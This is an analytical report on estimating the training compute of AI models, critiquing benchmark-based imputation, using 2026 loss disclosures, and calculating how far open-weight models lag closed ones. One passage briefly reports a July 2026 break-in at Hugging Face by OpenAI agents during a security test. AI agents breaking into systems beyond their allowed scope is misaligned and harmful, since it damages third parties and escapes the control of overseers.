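The curve's flat top makes the method unreliable for the strongest models. If *k* is 2, ten times the compute raises a score from 50% to 88%. A rise from 50% to 51% then corresponds to 5% more compute, but a rise from 98% to 99% corresponds to 125% more. Near the top of a test, one or two badly worded questions could double or halve the estimate. Taking the median over many tests limits the effect of any one test, but doesn't help if the model scores close to the ceiling on most of them.

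Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out models whose compute it knew, fitting the curves again without them, and estimating their compute as if it were secret. It left out four models one at a time, and then the three sizes of Llama 3 together. Llama 3.1 405B therefore appears twice:

| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
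| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, alone | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, with its family | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 70B, with its family | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, with its family | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 |

On average, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. Five of the seven were too high, and the typical estimate was about 1.4 times the true figure, but seven tests are too few to establish how large the bias is.

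DeepSeek-V2, a mixture-of-experts model released in May 2024, uses 21 billion of its 236 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 8.1 trillion tokens, so the rule of six gives 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The curves give 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, because that is how much compute the reference models needed to reach the same scores. DeepSeek-V2 needed only about a fifth as much. The method cannot distinguish a more efficient model from one trained with more compute, so it counts DeepSeek-V2's better design as extra compute.

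The estimate for a closed model with the same advantage over the reference models would be too high by the same factor. If the estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were 4.6 times too high, the true figure would be 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP. At $2 per chip-hour, that run would have cost about $11 million. An error that large is unlikely, because Amodei put the cost at "a few" tens of millions of dollars. An overestimate by a factor of two would easily fit his remark.

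Epoch AI tried to reduce the bias by using only reference models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, though it expected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to be more efficient still. The bias also grows over time, because developers keep getting more from the same compute while the reference models stay the same. Epoch AI therefore did not impute a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the other models, because the estimate would have been too high. It recorded only that the training run probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP, given the model's performance and Google's hardware.

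Video models share too few standard tests for Epoch AI to estimate their training compute from benchmark scores. It instead compared the quality of videos from OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 with those from Meta's Movie Gen, whose training took slightly less than 10^25 FLOP. It judged that Sora and Veo 2 both probably took more than 10^25 FLOP, but didn't give a specific estimate for either.

### Why reasoning models have no imputed figure

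Epoch AI also left out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. These models score higher partly because they use more compute while answering, so a curve fitted to non-reasoning models would overestimate their training compute.

The pre-training losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published for their models in late 2026 show how large the mistake would have been. Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. Developers measure it before reinforcement learning, so it reflects only the scale and quality of pre-training.

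机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the disclosures, lists these losses beside the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests:

| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, so OpenAI probably built all three on the same pre-trained model, or on very similar ones. Judged by its loss, GPT-4.5 had the strongest pre-training of the four by a clear margin. Estimating compute from benchmark scores would have made o3 look like the largest training run instead.

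Anthropic's figures support Epoch AI's estimates of the training compute for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two estimates, one based on test scores and the other on cost, are within 6% of each other. Anthropic's figures show a loss of 0.279 for both models, though the newer one scored 10 points higher. Equal losses would be hard to reconcile with a large difference in pre-training compute. Both estimation methods are very uncertain, however, so the close agreement is partly luck.

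### GPT-4.5

The estimate for GPT-4.5 conflicts with other evidence more clearly than any other in the table. It is 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, only three times the figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI released almost two years earlier. At Epoch AI's own growth rate of fivefold a year, a frontier training run in February 2025 would have used about 4.9 × 10^26 FLOP.

Epoch AI's note on Claude Opus 4 also conflicts with the imputed figure for GPT-4.5. In it, Epoch AI suggests that Opus 4 could be comparable in scale to "next-generation" models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. This seems to treat those two as similar in size, but the same list gives Grok 3 seven times the compute of GPT-4.5. Even at the upper end of the method's 90% interval, which is five times the imputed figure, GPT-4.5 would have taken 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, still less than Grok 3.

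The loss figures suggest that 6.4 × 10^25 is too low for GPT-4.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, it fell by 0.028 in little more than nine months, a drop that would take about 15 months at the average rate. The imputed figures for the two models imply only a 1.7-fold increase in compute over that time. Better data or methods could explain some of the drop, but a larger increase in compute seems more likely.

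Imputation can also underestimate compute. The largest model in the leave-one-out tests was Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and above that level the method has to extrapolate its curves into the range where they flatten out. GPT-4.5 was probably trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but this makes little difference to the record for closed models unless its compute also exceeded Grok 3's, because xAI released Grok 3 ten days earlier.

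### Anthropic's statement of December 2026

Developers seldom comment on outside estimates, so a statement from Anthropic in December 2026 is the best test of them so far. The statement was part of a debate about how to slow AI development if necessary. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's models and argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should use loss as a common measure for tracking progress and deciding when to pause. Anthropic's chief science officer replied two weeks later with the losses of his company's models and some information about compute.

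Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. He thought better algorithms had contributed more than compute to recent gains in ability, though he still considered compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. 机器之心 reported that he also thought it possible for a developer to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 operations.

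Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, made the same point on social media and said that many of the models had taken considerably less. The total apparently includes post-training, according to a clarification from McCandlish cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. This makes the statement stronger than if it covered only pre-training, since reinforcement learning now takes a large amount of compute.

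McCandlish said that disclosing this would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage. The company also had no obvious regulatory motive to understate its compute. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic had been urging lawmakers since June to lower the threshold for regulating large developers' models from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other companies.

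Outsiders who extrapolated from an earlier model could have greatly overestimated Anthropic's training compute. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP in February 2025 and Anthropic's runs had then grown fivefold a year, they would have reached 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP by February 2026 and 5.7 × 10^26 by November. But most of the year's releases used less than 10^26 FLOP. Some of these were small, cheap models that nobody would expect to follow the frontier trend, but Kaplan's statement also covers some of the leading models.

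The statement isn't direct evidence about Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025. But if the Opus models of early 2026 took less than 10^26, Opus 4 probably did too, which would put its training compute in the lower half of Epoch AI's range.

#### A fourfold correction

The discussion on LessWrong includes a revision by Vladimir Nesov, who has published some of the most detailed outside estimates of model sizes. Nesov started from what Anthropic charges per token and an assumed profit margin. Together with the speed and cost of the chips, these limit how many active parameters the company can afford to run for each token. The second step was to assume that Anthropic had trained the model on the most efficient number of tokens for its size:

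training compute = 6 × active parameters × (tokens per parameter × active parameters)

The compute estimate scales with the square of the number of active parameters, so if the model is half as large as assumed, it took a quarter of the estimated compute.

Nesov originally assumed that the Claude Opus 4 series had 650 billion active parameters and was trained on 120 tokens per active parameter, which gives 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP. After Anthropic's statement, Nesov revised these guesses to about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimate fell by a factor of about four, although neither assumption changed by more than a factor of two.

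The number format used in training is another source of error. Most recent chips do twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the ratio for Nvidia's Rubin chips is 4.4, according to backslashN's discussion. If the developer used 16-bit numbers and the estimator assumed 8-bit ones, an estimate based on hardware will be too high by the same factor. Nesov now suspects that Anthropic trained the Opus 4 series with 16-bit numbers.

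#### Claude Mythos 5

Kaplan's statement covers only "most" Claude models, and the most likely exceptions are Anthropic's largest, Mythos and Fable. An outside estimate from earlier in 2026 put Claude Mythos 5 at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, 13 times the level that most Claude models stayed under. The estimate and Kaplan's statement could both be correct.

However, the estimate has the same weaknesses as the one for the Opus series. *my picture of the present in ai*, another LessWrong discussion, shows how outsiders guess the size of such a model. A developer wants a model's parameters to fit in the memory of the machines that run it. If Anthropic designed Mythos for Google's TPUv7 chips, which have 192 gigabytes of memory each and work in groups of up to 9,216, the model could have about 10 trillion parameters. If it used about an eighth of them for each token, roughly 1.2 trillion would be active,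 but the discussion gives 800 billion as more likely.

The next table shows the training compute these guesses imply at 60 and 120 tokens per parameter, the two values that Nesov used for the Opus series.

| Active parameters | Tokens per active parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 trillion | 120 | 1.0 × 10^27 |
| 800 billion | 120 | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| 800 billion | 60 | 2.3 × 10^26 |

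Prices suggest that the lower rows are more accurate. Anthropic charged twice as much per input token for Mythos 5 as for Claude Opus 4.6. If Mythos 5 had twice as many active parameters and was trained on the same number of tokens per parameter, its training took four times the compute. That is about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, based on Nesov's revised figure for the Opus 4 series. Nesov uses the same figure when discussing Fable 5, the model Anthropic launched for general use in June 2026. Fable 5 and the preview version of Mythos have the same pre-training loss, 0.250, so Anthropic may have built both on the same pre-trained model.

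Mythos 5 probably took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, but 1.3 × 10^27 looks too high. If it took 3 × 10^26, it used less compute than Grok 3 and Grok 4. At 1.3 × 10^27, it would have used 2.6 times as much as the next-largest closed model, a lead of about seven months if training compute grows fivefold per year.

Nesov also lowered a forecast for Anthropic's next large model, from 6 × 10^27 FLOP to 1.5 × 10^27. Anthropic had not yet started training it. On 30 November its chief executive announced that the company would delay pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to work on security and alignment.

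### OpenAI and Google since GPT-5

OpenAI's disclosure covers 13 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, but gives their losses, not their compute. Cotra and Denain found that the loss began to fall about seven times faster in early 2026, at 0.156 a year. Much larger training runs could explain this, but so could better methods or data. OpenAI measured the losses on its own code, so training on more code, or on code more like OpenAI's, might also lower them quickly.

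It is risky to infer larger runs from the faster fall, because Anthropic's losses also fell much faster in 2026, when most of its models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, had a loss of 0.243, lower than the 0.248 of Claude Fable 5.1, released a month earlier. Opus models have smaller pre-trained bases than Fable models of the same generation, so the improvement probably came mainly from better methods.

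Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, *my picture of the present in ai* guessed that the model, codenamed Spud, had 6 to 7 trillion total parameters. As with Mythos, the figure depends on a guess about the company's hardware plans, in this case that OpenAI designed the model to fit in the 14 to 20 terabytes of memory in one of Nvidia's server racks. A small change in the number of active parameters would also greatly change the estimated compute.

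The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents during a security test provides weaker evidence of a closed model's training compute. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California's SB 53 did not apply to the incident. According to IT之家, McCandlish attributed this to the law's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. If that was the reason, the model behind the attack was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, even though OpenAI was by then among the companies with the most computing power. But McCandlish has no access to OpenAI's training records, and other limits in the law might have excluded the incident.

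Google's models since Gemini 1.0 Ultra are the least documented. Epoch AI imputed 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Gemini 1.5 Pro, less than a third of the estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it concluded only that training probably took more than 10^25 FLOP, because the model was at least as capable as 1.5 Pro and Google had plenty of chips. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Google had not published its losses by early December 2026.

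The compute estimates for Claude were too high, but that alone doesn't justify lowering the estimates for Google's and OpenAI's models. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its competitors do. If so, a competitor's model with the same test scores took more compute than Claude, and an estimate that is too high for Claude could be about right for that model.

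## The lag recalculated from 2023 to 2026

Measured by the matched-compute lag, the largest open-weight training run was about 6 months behind the closed models in September 2023, 7.5 months behind in July 2024 and 19 months behind in July 2025. By December 2026 the lag was 36 months, if no open-weight run had used more compute than Llama 3.1 405B's. The compute ratio, however, fell from 5.6 to 1.3 between 2023 and 2024, then rose to about 13.

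No source publishes the ratios and lags in the table, so they are calculated here from developers' own figures for the open-weight models and Epoch AI's estimates for the closed ones.

| Date | Open record (FLOP) | Closed record (FLOP) | Compute ratio | Ratio in months, at fivefold growth | Matched-compute lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Falcon-180B, 3.8 × 10^24 | GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 | 5.6 | 13 | 6 months |
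| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10^25 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0 × 10^25 | 1.3 | 2 | 7.5 months |
| July 2025 | Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10^25 | Grok 4, about 5 × 10^26 | 13 | 19 | 19 months |
| December 2026 | Llama 3.1 405B, unless a newer model has passed it | Grok 4, the largest known | 13 | 19 | 36 months |

The first two rows make the lag look steadier than it was. In both months a developer had just set a new open record, which is when the lag is shortest. On the day before Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, the open record belonged to Nemotron-4 340B. The first closed model to match its training compute was GPT-4, so the lag was 16 months. December 2026 also comes long after the last known record, so its lag is more fairly compared with 16 months than with 7.5, and it is still more than twice as long.

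Since July 2024 the lag has grown by one month every month. The ratio of the largest closed model's training compute to the largest open-weight model's stayed at 1.3 until February 2025, when Grok 3 raised it to 12.

These figures aren't directly comparable with the two published ones. The Falcon team's 18-month figure from 2023 came from a chart of many models over time, and Epoch AI's one-year figure from 2024 was for the lag in performance.

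### July 2025

Grok 4 and Kimi K2 both came out in July 2025. Grok 4 was the largest known closed training run, and Kimi K2 was the newest large open-weight model. The lag that month depends heavily on whether one measures it from Kimi K2 or from Llama 3.1 405B, which was still the open-weight model with the most training compute.

For Llama 3.1 405B, the compute ratio is

5 × 10^26 ÷ 3.8 × 10^25 = 13

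and at the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI reports for frontier language models, this converts to

12 × ln(13) ÷ ln(5) = 19 months

Calculating the matched-compute lag doesn't require a growth rate. The first closed model with at least as much training compute as Llama 3.1 405B was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google released in December 2023, also 19 months before July 2025.

The agreement is partly luck. Just before Grok 3 came out in February 2025, the ratio converted to 2 months, while the matched-compute lag was 14. Grok 3's release raised the converted figure to almost 19 months and left the matched-compute lag at 14. The matched-compute lag rose to match the converted figure by July only because five months had passed, and by December 2026 it exceeded the converted figure by 17 months.

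Grok 3 also moved Llama 3.1 405B out of the group that Epoch AI treats as close to the frontier. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts a model as near the largest training run if its training used more than 10% as much compute. Llama 3.1 405B used 76% as much compute as the largest closed run when Meta released it, but 8% as much once Grok 3 became the largest.

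Kimi K2 gives much larger numbers. On the figures in *Kimi K2*, its training took 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The ratio is

5 × 10^26 ÷ 3.0 × 10^24 = about 170

which converts to 38 months. GPT-4 seems to have been the first closed model to take more compute than Kimi K2. It came out in March 2023, so the matched lag is 28 months.

The two results for Kimi K2 differ by 10 months because GPT-4 used much more training compute than earlier closed models. The 28 months is the time since the release of GPT-4, the first closed model trained with at least as much compute as Kimi K2. GPT-4 used about seven times as much, so if compute had grown smoothly at fivefold a year, some closed model would have passed Kimi K2's level well before GPT-4 appeared. The 38 months is how long compute would take to grow 170-fold at that rate.

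Starting from Llama 3.1 405B is right for a policymaker who wants to know what scale of model can no longer be withdrawn, because it came from the largest training run whose weights anyone could download. Starting from Kimi K2 is more useful for judging whether open developers were keeping up with closed ones, because it shows the scale at which a leading open developer was training in 2025.

Grok 4 took about 13 times as much training compute as Llama 3.1 405B, the open-weight record, which took about 13 times as much as Kimi K2. On a logarithmic scale, about half of the 170-fold gap between Grok 4 and Kimi K2 therefore came from closed developers moving ahead of the open-weight record, and the other half came from open developers training new models far below it.

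scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, suggests another check, though for test scores and not compute. Two models rarely have exactly the same score, so a lag measured to the next closed model above will be too short, and one measured to the next below will be too long. The truth should lie between them. In compute, the closed records on either side of Llama 3.1 405B are GPT-4 Turbo, from November 2023, and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from a month later. In July 2025 that gave a range of 19 to 20 months.

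That range is narrow only because OpenAI and Google released the two models close together. It doesn't include errors in the compute estimates, which matter much more.

### December 2026

The 36-month lag depends on whether Llama 3.1 405B still holds the training-compute record among open-weight models and whether Gemini 1.0 Ultra was the first closed model to match it.

Gemini 1.0 Ultra has gone the same 36 months without an open-weight model matching its size. That is already more than twice the 16 months it took for one to match GPT-4.

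A new open record would change the lag only at certain levels of compute, since few closed models have set records:

| Largest open-weight run by December 2026 (FLOP) | First closed model to match it | Matched-compute lag |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 × 10^25 to 5.0 × 10^25 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, December 2023 | 36 months |
| more than 5.0 × 10^25, up to 4.6 × 10^26 | Grok 3, February 2025 | 22 months |
| more than 4.6 × 10^26, up to 5 × 10^26 | Grok 4, July 2025 | 17 months |

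An open model could therefore use 30% more training compute than Llama 3.1 405B without changing the lag. Slightly more compute than that would cut the lag by 14 months, but a further increase, even ninefold, would not reduce it any more.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the model most likely to have crossed the first threshold. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026 and K3.1 Pro's on 4 November, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. The two models use the same attention mechanism in 69 of their 93 layers. In the other 24, Kimi K3 compares each token with every earlier one, while K3.1 Pro first selects up to 2,048 earlier positions and compares the token only with those.

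The similarity suggests that Moonshot may have made K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further, though it could also have trained the two models separately. If K3.1 Pro has the 104 billion active parameters that Moonshot gives for Kimi K3, the original and further training together would need about 61 trillion tokens to take the record and 80 trillion to shorten the lag. The new attention mechanism makes the higher figure harder to reach, because it reduces the extra compute that long passages take.

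A training run of 80 trillion tokens would use more than twice as many as Alibaba reportedly used for Qwen3. Kimi K3.1 Pro may therefore have set a new record, but it probably didn't shorten the lag. Amazon's Ergo could have done either, because the calculation lacks both its active parameter count and its token count.

Reflection's Beam, another recent release, is not the largest open-weight model by training compute. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists 501 billion parameters, 23.4 billion of them active, and 23.8 trillion pre-training tokens. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, that comes to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of Llama 3.1 405B's total.

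Reflection also did an unusually large amount of reinforcement learning, using 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for four weeks. Beam made more than 100 million attempts at practice tasks in that time. At 100 million attempts, it would have had to write and train on an average of 1.9 million tokens per attempt to reach Llama 3.1 405B's training compute. That is nearly twice as much text as Beam can handle at once.

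Newer open-weight models are further behind on this measure than Kimi K2 was:

| Model | Weights released | Training compute (FLOP) | Time since a closed model first took as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 28 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | probably 1 to 3 × 10^25 | 32 to 40 months |
| Beam | November 2026 | 3.3 × 10^24, pre-training only | 44 months |

Kimi K3's lag is longer than Kimi K2's, even though its training run was probably three to ten times larger, because of the burst of closed releases in 2023. At the low end of Kimi K3's compute range, its first match is GPT-4, the same as Kimi K2's, so the year between the two Kimi models is added to the lag. At the high end, its first match is Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which makes the lag nine months shorter.

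The lag in ability was far shorter. The analyst scaling01 put Kimi K3 about 4 to 5 months behind the leading American models on Epoch AI's capability index, but thought this figure was too low, partly because such an index doesn't account for overall compute. A country with more compute can run more copies of a model, faster, even if each copy scores the same. This is a reason to track computing capacity alongside test scores, but the relevant capacity is the chips available to run models, which the size of a training run indicates only indirectly.

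### Leaving out xAI and changing the estimates

Most of the compute estimates for closed models are uncertain by a factor of several, and the two largest are for xAI models. The next table shows how the July 2025 ratio and the two later lags change under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Compute ratio, July 2025 | Matched-compute lag, July 2025 | Matched-compute lag, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
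| Central estimates | 13 | 19 months | 36 months |
| No xAI models | 3.9 | 19 months | 36 months |
| No xAI models or Claude Opus 4 | 1.7 | 19 months | 36 months |
| xAI's runs a third of the estimated size | 4.4 | 19 months | 36 months |
| xAI's runs three times the estimated size | 39 | 19 months | 36 months |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra smaller than Llama 3.1 405B | 13 | 14 months | 31 months |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra and GPT-4o both smaller | 13 | 5 months | 22 months |
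| GPT-4 twice the estimated size | 13 | 28 months | 45 months |

Each of these assumptions affects at most one of the two measures, because the ratio depends on the largest closed run and the lag depends on the earliest closed run that used more compute than Llama 3.1 405B.

The ratio is the less robust of the two. Without xAI, the closed model with the most training compute in July 2025 would be Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI lists its compute as 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP but labels that estimate "speculative", its lowest confidence level. Epoch AI's probable range for the model gives a ratio between 1.3 and 5.3, or a lag of 2 to 12 months.

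If Claude Opus 4 is also left out, the closed model with the most training compute is GPT-4.5, at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The lead over Llama 3.1 405B then shrinks to 1.7-fold, or 4 months. GPT-4.5 probably took more compute than this estimate. If the estimate is too low by a factor of five, the limit of the method's 90% interval, the lead would be about eightfold. A closed lead of more than tenfold in 2025 therefore depends on two models from one company.

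Those two estimates are unlikely to be wrong by enough to erase the lead. TechBriefly reports that xAI trained Grok 3 on about 200,000 chips. If these were H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, they would have needed less than six days to do as much computation as Llama 3.1 405B's entire training run.

The matched-compute lag has a different weakness, which is that Gemini 1.0 Ultra may not have taken more compute than Llama 3.1 405B. Its compute estimate is only about 30% higher, and the estimate's "low-precision" label seems to allow for an error of up to a factor of ten. If nine in ten such estimates are that accurate, and they are equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance that Gemini 1.0 Ultra took more compute is only about 58%.

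If it didn't, the next candidate is GPT-4o, from May 2024, whose estimated training compute almost exactly equals Llama 3.1 405B's. If GPT-4o also fell short, the first match would be Grok 3, from February 2025, and the lag in December 2026 would be 22 months.

The first match could also have come before Gemini 1.0 Ultra. On the same assumptions, there is about a 35% chance that GPT-4 Turbo took more compute than Llama 3.1 405B. That would lengthen the lag by only a month, since OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo a month before Gemini 1.0 Ultra. If the first match was GPT-4, the December 2026 lag would lengthen to 45 months. For that, GPT-4's training compute would have to be 1.8 times the estimate, which is just inside the estimate's 90% interval.

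The range for December 2026 is therefore 22 to 45 months. The lower end holds even if a newer open model has passed Llama 3.1 405B, as long as that model used no more compute than Grok 3. The September 2023 lag of 6 months is fairly certain by comparison, because the estimate of GPT-4's compute would have to be more than five times too high for GPT-4 to have used less than Falcon-180B.

### Dating models by the release of their weights

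The series dates each open-weight model from the day its developer published the weights. The choice of date matters mainly for xAI's models.

Grok-2 was first released in 2024, a year before Çıtak reported that xAI had published the weights. Dating it from 2024 doesn't change the open record if it took less compute to train than Llama 3.1 405B. Even if it took slightly more, Gemini 1.0 Ultra would still be the first closed model to match it.

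Grok 3 shows why it is better to date an open-weight model from the release of its weights. Nobody outside xAI could download Grok 3 in July 2025. But if xAI published the weights tomorrow and a database listed the model as open-weight from February 2025, when it first came out, the open record for July 2025 would rise from 3.8 × 10^25 to 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The ratio for that month would fall from 13 to 1.1. The lag would fall from 19 months to zero, because the first closed model to match Grok 3's training compute was Grok 4, released that same month.

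Dating models by the release of their weights would change only the current figures, not those for July 2025. The ratio in December 2026 would fall to 1.1, a lag of less than a month. The matched-compute lag would fall to 22 months. The first model to use that much compute was Grok 3 itself, when it was still closed, so this lag would measure how long xAI waited to publish the weights.

As far as the available evidence shows, xAI has not released Grok 3's weights. *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open sourcing Grok 3*, a summary of an online discussion, described the model as still available mainly through proprietary interfaces. The summary is a weak source, and xAI could have published the weights since. A release would be easy to confirm on a public download site.

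### Closed models known to be under 10^26 FLOP

The largest closed training run may also be a poor guide to how much compute a leading closed model needs. In December 2026, Kaplan stated that most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. That is at most 2.6 times the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, or 7 months of growth at the usual rate.

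This figure is only an upper limit. McCandlish said that many of the models took considerably less compute, so some may have taken less than Llama 3.1 405B. If Kimi K3's training run took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the models would have taken at most 5 times as much compute as Kimi K3.

So the ratio of 13 mostly reflects how much compute xAI chose to use. It doesn't show that a developer needed 13 times Llama 3.1 405B's compute to reach the frontier in 2026. The restriction doesn't change the matched-compute lag, since Gemini 1.0 Ultra's estimated training compute is also below 10^26 FLOP.

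### Closed runs without an estimate

All these calculations leave out closed models whose compute nobody has estimated, and there are many of them. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public record on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. He took compute figures mainly from Epoch AI's database and checked how many systems had one:

| | Systems in the audit | With a compute estimate | Without one |
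|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 27 | 8 | 19 |
| Open-weight | 35 | 35 | 0 |

The 19 closed systems without an estimate include every closed model from 2026 in the sample. Costa tried to relate training compute to METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Only seven systems had both figures. None of the open-weight systems had a time horizon, so Costa could not make the comparison for open models.

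The split is probably less extreme among AI models in general. Costa chose systems partly because they had the records his analysis needed, which would favour open-weight models with known compute. He calls his sample an audit, not a census, and lists four systems he knew were missing. Open-weight models can also lack the necessary figures, as Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo do. Epoch AI's count for an earlier year, 2023, is less lopsided, with compute figures for 44 of the 70 notable base models, but it doesn't separate open from closed models.

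Costa argues that the gaps are unlikely to be random, because whether developers disclose compute depends on their policies, the model's openness, and the year. Such gaps could bias an average or a fitted line in either direction, depending on whether the missing models are large or small.

A record is the largest value in a set, so adding a missing model can raise it or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it. An unknown closed run can therefore only make the true compute ratio higher than the calculated one and move the first closed match to an earlier date, which would make the true lag longer. Unknown open-weight runs have the opposite effect on both measures.

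The matched-compute lag is less sensitive to the missing data than the ratio is. An unrecorded closed model would affect the 36-month figure only if it came out before December 2023 and used at least as much training compute as Llama 3.1 405B, so the missing 2026 models can't affect it. If an open-weight model passed 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, unrecorded closed models from before February 2025 would matter too, because one of them might have reached that level before Grok 3.

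The ratio for December 2026 could be too low. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, but almost nobody has published reliable estimates for the closed models that came after it. If the compute used for the largest closed run had kept growing fivefold a year from July 2025, it would have reached about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. The ratio would then be about 130, ten times the figure in the first table, which would convert to a lag of 36 months.

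The record may not have grown so much. Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that the largest models of any period are usually publicly known, and a run ten times the size of Grok 4's would be hard to hide. Anthropic's models also took far less compute than the trend suggests. The outside estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for Claude Mythos 5, which is probably too high, would give a ratio of 34, or a lag of 26 months.

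Errors in the existing estimates have the opposite effect. The largest of several uncertain estimates is more likely to be an overestimate. If five closed models all used exactly the same compute, and nine in ten estimates were accurate to within a factor of three, the highest of the five estimates would typically be about twice the true figure. This would inflate the ratio, and it could also make a closed model appear to match the open record before any closed model had.

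Too few closed models near the record have estimates to calculate reliably which effect is larger. The two effects may partly cancel out in 2023 and 2024, when most of the leading closed models have at least a rough estimate. The missing models probably matter more in 2026, so the ratio of 13 is probably an underestimate.

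## What budgets and chips show about smaller open-weight runs

Some open-weight developers trained small models because they lacked compute, and others because they preferred to use it for something else. A run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's would have taken nearly half of Z.ai's yearly budget for research compute and about 70% of MiniMax's. DeepSeek's founder told investors that only a shortage of compute kept the company from training larger models. But OpenAI, Meta and Reflection have also released small open-weight models, though all three had the resources to train larger ones.

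### Research budgets and final runs

Epoch AI wrote in an April 2026 essay that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. OpenAI spent even more. A company with a tenth of a rival's compute has to run fewer experiments, serve fewer users or train smaller models, but the ratio alone doesn't show which.

The documents for MiniMax's and Z.ai's January 2026 share listings in Hong Kong provide better evidence because they give each company's spending on compute for research and development (R&D). In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared this spending with the cost of the final training runs for the models the companies released. They matched each spending period to models released one quarter later, since a company pays for a model's development months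 before its release. They converted each model's training compute into dollars by assuming a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour and a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different prices and utilisation rates to estimate the uncertainty in the result. The figures for OpenAI come from an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

| Company | Spending period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Cost of final runs |
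|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

The companies used the rest for experiments, synthetic data and models they never released. The shares are similar to the one for Olmo 3, whose final runs took 18% of the chip-hours its developers used for training.

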